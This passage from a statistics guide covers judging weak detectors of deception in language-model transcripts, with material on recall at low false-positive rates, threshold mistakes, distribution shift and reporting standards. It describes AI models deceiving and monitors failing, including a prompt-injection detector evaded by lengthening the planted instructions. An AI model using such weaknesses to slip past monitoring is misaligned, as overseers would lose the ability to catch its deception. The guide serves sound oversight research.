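Detector B can gain precision by giving up recall, but Detector A can't gain a useful amount this way because even its highest scores are only slightly more common among deceptive transcripts than among honest ones.

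We can't calculate these recalls from the AUC without the bell-curve assumption. False positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector could miss every positive at a false positive rate of 1% and still have an AUC of 0.99.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found a real case of this kind. They ran the simplest privacy attack, which uses only the model's loss, on an image classifier and got a balanced accuracy of 60%. But of the 1% of items with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be training data, only 48% were. Its useful signal was at the other end of the ranking, where it correctly classified all of the 1% of items with the highest loss as not training data.

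Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Only the first is a serious threat to privacy. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, along with the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale.

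A flag can still be strong evidence when recall is low at such a rate. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with an average AUC of 0.826 that, on one dataset, finds only 2.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A flag at that threshold multiplies the odds of membership by 26, more than a flag from detector B does for deception.

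The deception probe in *AgentDecept* shows how quickly recall can fall. Zhang and colleagues had an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read the agents' transcripts. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to detect falsifications, which are claims that the record of the run contradicts. They tested the probe on 37 runs with a falsification and 295 without.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
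| AUC | 0.979 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 100% |
| Recall at a 2% false positive rate | 56.8% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 18.9% |

With only 37 positives, these recalls are imprecise. The 95% interval is 41% to 71% at the 2% setting and 9% to 34% at the 1% setting.

The units also differ, because recall counts whole runs while the false positive rates count single turns. An average run has 16 turns, so if false alarms hit turns independently, a rate of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in 15% of honest runs. The AUC suggests that the false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs than that. At the strictest threshold, the probe misses 81% of the runs with a falsification, and any honest run it flags must score higher than all of those. An AUC of 0.979 leaves only 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, so if it comes from the same scores for whole runs, the probe can flag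 at most 0.021/0.81, or 2.6%, of the honest runs. A paper could make this calculation unnecessary by reporting both rates for the unit that a reviewer would read.

The ranking of detectors can depend on the false positive rate used to compare them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines a safety classifier with either perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) or Mahalanobis distance, two measures of how unusual an input is. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combination with perplexity catches slightly more misaligned answers, 36.0% against 34.9%. At 2%, the combination with Mahalanobis distance catches more, 56.3% against 48.2%. It's best to choose the rate before seeing the results, based on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

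### How thresholds go wrong

To get a false positive rate of 1%, a researcher scores honest transcripts and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. This is easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the earlier paper's method and its released code.

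The probe scores each token, and a reply's score is the average of its token scores. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the token scores pooled from all the honest replies, but it should have used the 99th percentile of the reply scores. Correcting this reduced recall on the test set of role-played deception from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold caught fewer deceptive replies, so it must have been higher, which means the original flagged more than 1% of the honest replies used to set it.

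This can happen when long replies dominate a pool of tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 honest replies, of which 20 have five tokens each and unusually high scores, while the other 980 have 200 tokens each. The short replies contribute only about 0.05% of the tokens, so they barely affect the pool's 99th percentile. A threshold set at that percentile could therefore flag all 20 of them, which is 2% of the replies.

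A correctly set threshold can also fail when the data change. Suppose honest transcripts in real use score half a standard deviation higher than in the invented test set. If scores follow a bell curve, detector B's false positive rate would rise from 5% to 12.6%. A threshold meant to give 0.1% would give 0.48%, nearly five times as many false alarms as planned. The same shift raises the false positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter, because a stricter threshold lies further out in the tail.

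Abbasi and colleagues measured shifts like this by training detectors on four domains, such as email and banking, and testing them on a fifth with unfamiliar tools. For the detector with the AUC of 0.879, the false positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%. They then reset the thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, so that the detectors would flag the same share of runs as before. This lowered that detector's average false positive rate to 22–31%. But when they set another detector's threshold for a prevalence of 2%, its recall fell to 12–27%.

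Attackers can cause a shift on purpose. That first detector relied partly on the length of the text that an agent's tools returned, and an attacker can partly control that length. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted instructions, the detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked the agent.

Anyone deploying a detector should therefore set its threshold using whole items of the kind it will flag, drawn from the setting where it will run, and check the resulting rate on separate items. They should repeat the check whenever the model, its tools or its users change.

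### How many negatives a low rate needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in testing can still raise many in use. If its true false positive rate is f, it gets through n independent honest transcripts without a false alarm with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

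The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. (The earlier intervals for 0 flags in 100 reached about 3.6% because they left 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end.) The last column below shows the precision each clean result would guarantee for a detector with 70% recall.

| Honest transcripts without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Lowest precision at 1 in 1,000 |
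| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 2.3% |
| 1,900 | 0.16% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 96% |

Even if the classifier flagged none of the 1,900 honest transcripts in the invented set, most of its flags in real use could still be false. The transcripts also have to be independent, so 10,000 rewordings of 50 conversations would not support the limit in the third row.

One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested used the full text of each run and flagged none of 825 negatives. They put the upper limit on its false positive rate at 0.4%, which guarantees a precision of at least 77% at a prevalence of 2%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same limit would guarantee only about 15%. The limit applies only to data like the test set. This detector had learned the templates that generated the test data, and its AUC was 0.52 on runs from a different benchmark.

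The 3/n rule works for any event that a test fails to find. In *AgentDecept*, the judge found no deception in 472 runs of Claude Opus 5. The true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 6,000 in a million, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

If a detector raises k false alarms, the relative standard error of the measured false-alarm rate is about 1/√k. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about 20% of its value takes 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 honest transcripts.

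### Ranking items for review

A detector can be too weak to justify acting on its flags and still be useful for deciding what to read first. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts are deceptive, and reviewers can read 10,000. Reading 10,000 at random would find about 10 of the deceptive ones. If the scores follow bell curves, reading the 10,000 that detector A scores highest would find about 24, and reading the 10,000 that detector B scores highest would find about 430.

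Ranking transcripts by detector A's score helps more here than using its flags. If the reviewers read a random 10,000 of its 440,000 flagged transcripts, they would find only 13 positives. The advantage of ranking depends entirely on the top of the list, though, and the top can lack any useful signal, as it did for the privacy attack that was right about only 48% of its most confident guesses. A researcher who proposes a detector for this purpose should measure how many positives are in the top 1%.

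Running a second test on the flagged items can raise precision quickly if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. If the second test also multiplies the odds of deception by 14, a transcript that both it and detector B flag has a 16% chance of being deceptive at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, although requiring both flags catches only 49% of deception. This is close to the weak hope that Cooney and colleagues find plausible for lie detectors. Two probes trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes, so combining them would raise precision much less.

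### Estimating how common deception is

A detector's errors matter less when we want to know how often a model deceives and don't need to identify the transcripts. If a share y of transcripts gets flagged, we can solve the earlier formula for the flagged share to get the prevalence:

p = (y − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With a million transcripts and a true prevalence of 5%, chance variation in y gives detector A's prevalence estimate a standard error of only 0.36 percentage points. But we also have to know the false positive rate almost exactly. In the invented test set, detector A's false positive rate is 44%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Dividing by the 14-point gap between its true and false positive rates turns this into an error of nearly 8 points in the prevalence. Collecting more real transcripts wouldn't reduce that error.

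For detector B, the corresponding error is about 0.8 points, including the uncertainty in its true positive rate. That is small enough to estimate a prevalence of 5%, but far too large for one of 0.1%.

Weak detectors are better at measuring changes in the rate of deception than the rate itself. If deception rose from 5% to 10% between two months, the share of transcripts that detector A flags would rise by 0.7 percentage points. With a million transcripts a month, the standard error of this difference is 0.07 points, so the rise would be clear. An error in the assumed false positive rate doesn't affect this comparison, as long as the true false positive rate is the same in both months.

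### Pooling many weak judgments

Combining weak judgments about the same question can also improve accuracy. If 101 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, the number of correct votes averages 55.6 with a standard deviation of 5. A majority needs 51 votes, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

Correlation between the votes removes most of this gain. If each pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 101 votes and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 11, so the votes are about as informative as nine independent ones, and the majority is right about 62% of the time. Adding thousands more votes would hardly help, because shared mistakes don't average out. If one language model is asked the same question 101 times, its answers are likely to be correlated in this way.

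In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) applied pooling to privacy attacks that are close to chance on short texts. They divided each text into passages, combined ten existing attack scores for each passage, and compared the passages as a group with passages known not to be in the training data. The table gives AUCs for a 6.9-billion-parameter model on texts from its training data and the matching held-out sets.

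| Unit | arXiv papers | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

An AUC of 0.528 per paragraph would justify almost no conclusion about a single paragraph, but an AUC of 0.943 is a substantial signal for a publisher asking whether a developer trained on its archive. The Hacker News results are much less certain, with a reported spread of 0.34 around an AUC of 0.709.

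If every paragraph supplied independent evidence, 500 arXiv papers should give an AUC very close to 1, so the paragraphs probably share some errors. Pooling also requires all the items to have the same answer, as they do here, because either the whole collection was in the training data or none of it was. Pooling a model's transcripts could show that the model tends to deceive, but not which conversations were deceptive.

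Irrelevant differences add up in the same way as real signals. If one publisher's style gave its paragraphs slightly higher scores than the comparison texts, pooling thousands of them would make that difference look like strong evidence of training. Puerto and colleagues avoided most of this risk by using data with a ready-made split into training and held-out texts. A publisher in a real dispute would need unpublished comparison texts of the same kind and a blind baseline tested on whole collections.

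### When a flag is worth following up

Whether a detector's precision is high enough depends on what a review costs and what it achieves. Let c be the cost of reviewing one transcript and b the benefit of catching a deceptive one. A review is worthwhile on average if

probability of deception > c/b

Say a review costs $5, catching a deceptive transcript is worth $1,000, and 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. A transcript is then worth reviewing if the probability that it is deceptive exceeds 0.5%. Detector B's flags are right 1.4% of the time, so they are worth reviewing. Per million transcripts, the reviews cost about $253,000 and catch 700 deceptive transcripts, worth $700,000. Detector A's flags are right 0.13% of the time, and reviewing them would cost $2.2 million per million transcripts for a gain of $580,000.

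A detector is useful in this way only if its answer changes what we do. At this prevalence, a transcript has a 0.13% chance of being deceptive if detector A flags it and a 0.075% chance if it doesn't. If c/b is below 0.075%, we should read every transcript, and if it is above 0.13%, we should read none. At $5 per review, detector A's flags therefore matter only if catching a deceptive transcript is worth between about $3,800 and $6,700. For detector B, the range is about $360 to $15,800. (Ranking by score can widen these ranges, because the highest-scoring transcripts have a higher chance of being deceptive than the average flagged one.)

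The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a bank, which can tolerate more false alarms if a flag leads to a phone call before a large transfer than if it blocks routine calls. The National Research Council advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never directly to action against the employee.

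The benefit can shrink as false alarms accumulate. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most power station and factory operators would lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, 98.6% of Detector B's alarms would be false, and a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully may miss the deceptive transcripts it does flag. One precaution is to slip known deceptive transcripts into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

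False reassurance is also harmful. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures, so a test that does better than chance may still be worse than no test.

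## Wording the claim and writing the report

Saying that detector A "works" could mean that its score isn't due to luck, that it responds to deception rather than some other feature of the test set, that it would do as well on new transcripts, or that it is useful in practice. These claims need different evidence. For each, the table gives an acceptable and an overstated sentence about detector A's results on the invented test set.

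| Claim | Evidence it needs | Acceptable | Overstated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score is not luck | An interval or test that uses the right unit and allows for every attempt | "Detector A's balanced accuracy was 57% (95% interval 52% to 62%), where guessing gives 50%." | "Detector A detects deception (p = 0.004)." |
| The signal concerns deception | Blind baselines, and honest transcripts that resemble deceptive ones | "Detector A scored 2 points above a word counter (interval −3.5 to 7.5), so length may explain its result." | "Detector A can tell when a model intends to deceive." |
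| It holds on new data | A test of the finished detector on transcripts from another source | "We tested detector A on transcripts from one source only." | "Deception is detectable in language models." |
| It makes a usable detector | Precision at the real prevalence, with a threshold checked where the detector will run | "If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, about one flag in 760 will be right." | "Detector A gives developers a safeguard against deception." |

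Detector A's results support only the claim that its score isn't luck. The numbers in the overstated sentences are correct, but the sentences mislead because they leave out the test conditions or claim something the researchers never tested.

Later claims in the table usually depend on earlier ones, but not always. A classifier that only counts words would pass a test on new data if deceptive transcripts were longer there too, and it might be useful for a while. But it would fail without warning if the model started telling shorter lies.

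### Null results

Researchers often write "no effect" when a p-value is above 0.05. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. There may be no difference worth caring about, or the test may have been too small or noisy to find one.

Suppose a researcher tests another detector, C, on the invented set, and it flags 51 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 950 of the 1,900 honest ones. Its balanced accuracy is 50.5%, with a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of 45.5% to 55.5%. "Detector C found no signal" would overstate the result, since its true balanced accuracy could be 5 points above chance. The report should give the upper end of the interval, which is roughly the largest effect consistent with the data.

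No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting the data, choose a margin, which is the smallest distance from chance that would matter.
2. Test whether the true score is below chance plus the margin.
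3. Test whether the true score is above chance minus the margin.
4. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, conclude that the true score is within the margin.

Suppose the researcher chose a margin of 5 points in advance because a detector below 55% wouldn't be worth running. (In the earlier example, reviewers who can read 10,000 of a million transcripts would find about 19 deceptive ones instead of 10 if they ranked the transcripts by a 55% detector's scores.) Detector C's 50.5% is 1.75 standard errors below 55% (p = 0.04) and 2.1 standard errors above 45% (p = 0.02). Both tests succeed, so the researcher can write, "Detector C's balanced accuracy is within 5 points of chance on transcripts like these."

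Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin is a quicker way to get the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), which applies the method to AUCs from repeated training runs, recommends publishing this interval beside the margin. Readers who prefer a different margin can then check the interval against it.

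It helps to run this test alongside the usual one against chance. The table uses the 5-point margin throughout. The last result comes from a test with classes of equal size.

| Result | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50.2% of a million items | 50.1% to 50.3% | 50.1% to 50.3% | Above chance, but too little to matter |
| Detector A, 57% | 52.0% to 62.0% | 52.8% to 61.2% | Above chance, and may be large enough to matter |
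| Detector C, 50.5% | 45.5% to 55.5% | 46.3% to 54.7% | Not clearly above chance, and too close to it to matter |
| 55 of 100 items | 45.2% to 64.8% | 46.8% to 63.2% | Inconclusive |

Detector C was lucky to pass the equivalence test. On this test set, a detector that performs at chance would pass only about one time in four, because its measured score would have to be within 0.8 points of 50%. Raising the probability of passing to 80% would take about 240 deceptive transcripts instead of 100. Anyone who hopes to publish a convincing null result should do this calculation before collecting data.

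### Where the margin comes from

The margin should be based on how the result will be used. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people with back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. Patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when the difference reaches 9 millimetres, so a treatment that changes the mark by less has no effect they would notice.

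Machine learning papers seldom have such a natural reference point. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses a margin of 0.03 in correlation to compare simple and more complex probes on ten models. It sets this margin at twice an empirical tolerance for differences between a model's best layers. This is a reasonable way to decide that two probes are interchangeable, but it doesn't establish whether a gap of 0.03 would matter to someone using them.

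Another option is to have no fixed margin and report the smallest one that the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect significant. It reports

smallest margin = AUC − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

when the test is at the 5% level. (For an AUC below 0.5, use 0.5 − AUC instead.) In the *CheckMIABench* tests of membership inference, for example, the highest AUC was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.013, which gives a margin of 0.034. "The data rule out an AUC above about 0.534" is more informative than "the attack failed".

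Researchers who choose an equivalence margin after seeing the data can always find one that passes, so a margin chosen this way can't support a claim of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore calls such margins "exclusion bounds". One of its replications, with a sample of 33, had an estimated effect of −0.08 standard deviations but could rule out only effects of 0.43 or more. The paper rightly treats that result as inconclusive.

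### Too little data, access or compute

A detector may also do badly because its developers had too little access, data or compute. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three for probes that detect whether a language model's reply is a lie. They used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probes' input included the question and the reply but not that prompt.

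At the lowest level of access, a probe got only the text of the reply. The next level added a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and later levels added activations one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes, which had 1,200 to 30,000 parameters, on 100 to 3,000 transcripts, then tested them on the same kind of lie and on three other kinds.

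| Change | Effect on AUC, same kind of lie | Effect on AUC, other kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding activations from the layer nearest the output | +0.13 | varies with the model and the kind of lie |
| More transcripts, without activations | +0.17 | no similar decline to the one with activations |
| More transcripts, with activations | +0.06 | −0.015 to −0.028 |
| A probe 25 times larger | +0.023 | +0.030 |

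Access mattered most for familiar lies. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no activations had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the AUC was 0.98. Layers beyond the one nearest the output each added 0.01 or less. A researcher with only text and a few transcripts could easily have underestimated how detectable these lies are.

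Even with the most data and full access, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar lies. It was close to chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral) when a model under pressure gave a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra data and access may tune a probe more closely to the lies it was trained on, including traces of the instruction to lie. "More data is needed" would therefore be a poor explanation for the 0.49, unless it means data on other kinds of lies.

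In another of their tasks, the auditor had to detect when a developer had passed off a classifier's answer to one input as its answer to another. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers got an AUC of about 0.50, no matter how much data or compute they had. Seeing the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing activations raised it further. The chance-level result therefore reflected the auditor's limited access.

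Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since other methods might do better with the same resources. But several of their plots show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test-set performance, so those scores are partly inflated by luck.

A paper on a weak detector should state how much data, access and compute the detector had, and report its score at several levels of each. If the score is still rising at the largest amount of training data, a shortage of data is a plausible explanation for the weak result, but if it levelled off much earlier, the paper needs a different explanation.

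### A template, filled in two ways

A short report of a weak result can cover everything in this order:

1. State what the detector looks for and what counts as one item, such as a token, a reply or a whole conversation.
2. Give the number of items in each class, and say who labelled them.
3. Give the scores of guessing and of the strongest blind classifier.
4. Give the main score with its interval, and name the method that produced the interval.
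5. State the size of the effect on a scale that readers can compare.
6. Give the true and false positive rates separately.
7. List every variant tried, including the ones you dropped.
8. Give the precision at the prevalence you expect in real use.
9. Say what the evidence doesn't cover.

Suppose that detector A is a probe, that people labelled the invented transcripts, and that the researchers fixed everything except the random seed before testing. Their paragraph could read:

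> We tested whether a probe on a language model's activations can tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones. Each test item is a whole transcript, and we labelled 100 as deceptive and 1,900 as honest by hand. Guessing has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, and a classifier that only counts words reached 55%. The probe reached 57% (95% interval 52% to 62%, normal approximation with a separate variance for each class). This is 14% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and it is not clearly better than counting words (difference 2 points, paired 95% interval −3.5 to 7.5). The probe flagged 58% of the deceptive transcripts (Wilson interval 48% to 67%) and 44% of the honest ones (42% to 46%). We chose this version in advance. Four others, differing only in random seed, reached 53%, 60%, 55% and 60%, and we tried no other prompts, layers or thresholds. If one transcript in 1,000 were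 deceptive, about one flag in 760 would be right. We used transcripts from a single source and cannot tell whether the probe responds to deception or to length.

The same counts and training runs could also produce this:

> On a benchmark of 2,000 transcripts, our probe detected deception significantly above chance (p = 0.004) and caught 58% of deceptive conversations. Deception raised the odds of a flag by 76%. Further training runs brought balanced accuracy to 60%, ten points above chance and five above a text-only baseline. A model's activations therefore reveal when it is lying, and our probe gives developers a practical tool for monitoring it.

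The misleading version contains only correct numbers, but it omits the false positive rate and the number of deceptive transcripts, and it presents the best of five runs as an improvement. The results support neither claim in its last sentence, that the signal concerns lying and that the detector is usable.

If a language model had labelled the transcripts, the report would have to say so and correct for its mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against running significance tests directly on a language model's judgments, even when the model agrees well with human raters. It recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a small sample and researchers use those labels to estimate the model's bias and correct the results. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this.

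### What published standards cover

Several checklists already cover parts of this template. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for medical prediction models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has its own checklist and rejects without review any paper that omits it.

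| Does it include an item on this? | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | NeurIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items in each class | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suitable baselines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty of the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason for the sample size | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the researchers chose the threshold | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether prevalence matches real use | In part | In part | Yes | No |
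| Blind baselines | No | No | No | No |
| Largest effect left open by a null result | No | No | No | No |

For a score near chance, the missing blind baseline is the most serious gap. Kapoor and colleagues warn about weak baselines and inputs that give away the answer, but a researcher could follow both warnings and never check whether length alone predicts the label. None of the four checklists requires researchers to report precision at the expected prevalence either. STARD-AI comes closest, with a full table of results against true labels and a statement of whether the data match the expected distribution of the condition. It also covers the other conditions that negative cases have, which would help readers see how many are hard to tell from positives.

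TRIPOD+AI has a separate reporting checklist for abstracts, which includes the number of positives and a confidence interval for performance. Many overstated claims about weak detectors would be harder to make if every abstract reported both.

The NeurIPS checklist has the most detailed advice on error bars. Authors should say what variation an error bar covers, such as random seeds or data splits, and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also disclose whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. This accounts for the computing power used on dropped variants, but not how many there were or how they scored.

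A checklist doesn't guarantee that authors report the information. NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the compute needed for error bars. One research team left the item on intended sample size blank in its completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

Surveys suggest that reporting is poor. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered papers that introduced benchmarks, and papers on detectors may do better or worse.

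Reporting a significance test isn't enough. Neumann, Plastino and colleagues (2020), in *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, examined the 17 articles that used classification in a 2017 volume of the journal *Machine Learning*. Eight had no significance test, and the other nine reported neither an effect size nor the test's power.

The only evidence for alignment research is a small pilot by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. If the pattern holds more widely, readers of alignment papers will usually find limitations stated but little evidence that a weak result can be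 reproduced elsewhere.

### Figures

Every plot of a weak result needs lines at chance and at the strongest blind baseline. Without them, readers tend to judge a score by its distance from the bottom of the plot. In a bar chart that starts at zero, detector A's bar at 57% is only 14% taller than a bar for guessing at 50%, but it is four and a half times as tall if the chart starts at 48%.

A shortened axis is sometimes better than one that starts at zero. A balanced accuracy of zero means the detector is wrong about everything, and on a scale from 0% to 100% it can be hard to see whether an interval includes 50%. A dot with an interval, on an axis from 40% to 70%, shows the result more clearly. The caption should mention the shortened axis, and plots that readers will compare should all use the same range.

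Arawjo prefers confidence intervals to standard errors in figures, because standard errors make overconfident conclusions more likely. For detector A, an unlabelled bar of one standard error would run from 54.5% to 59.5%, half the width of the 95% interval. Arawjo also recommends gradient plots, which show uncertainty with shading, and cites research in which people drew better-calibrated conclusions from them than from bar charts with error bars.

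A comparison between two detectors needs its own plot of the difference, with a line at zero. If there are several seeds or datasets, it's best to draw a point for each, because an average of 57% can hide a range from 40% to 90%. For a null result, a shaded band around chance can mark the margin chosen in advance, so readers can see whether the 90% interval fits inside it.
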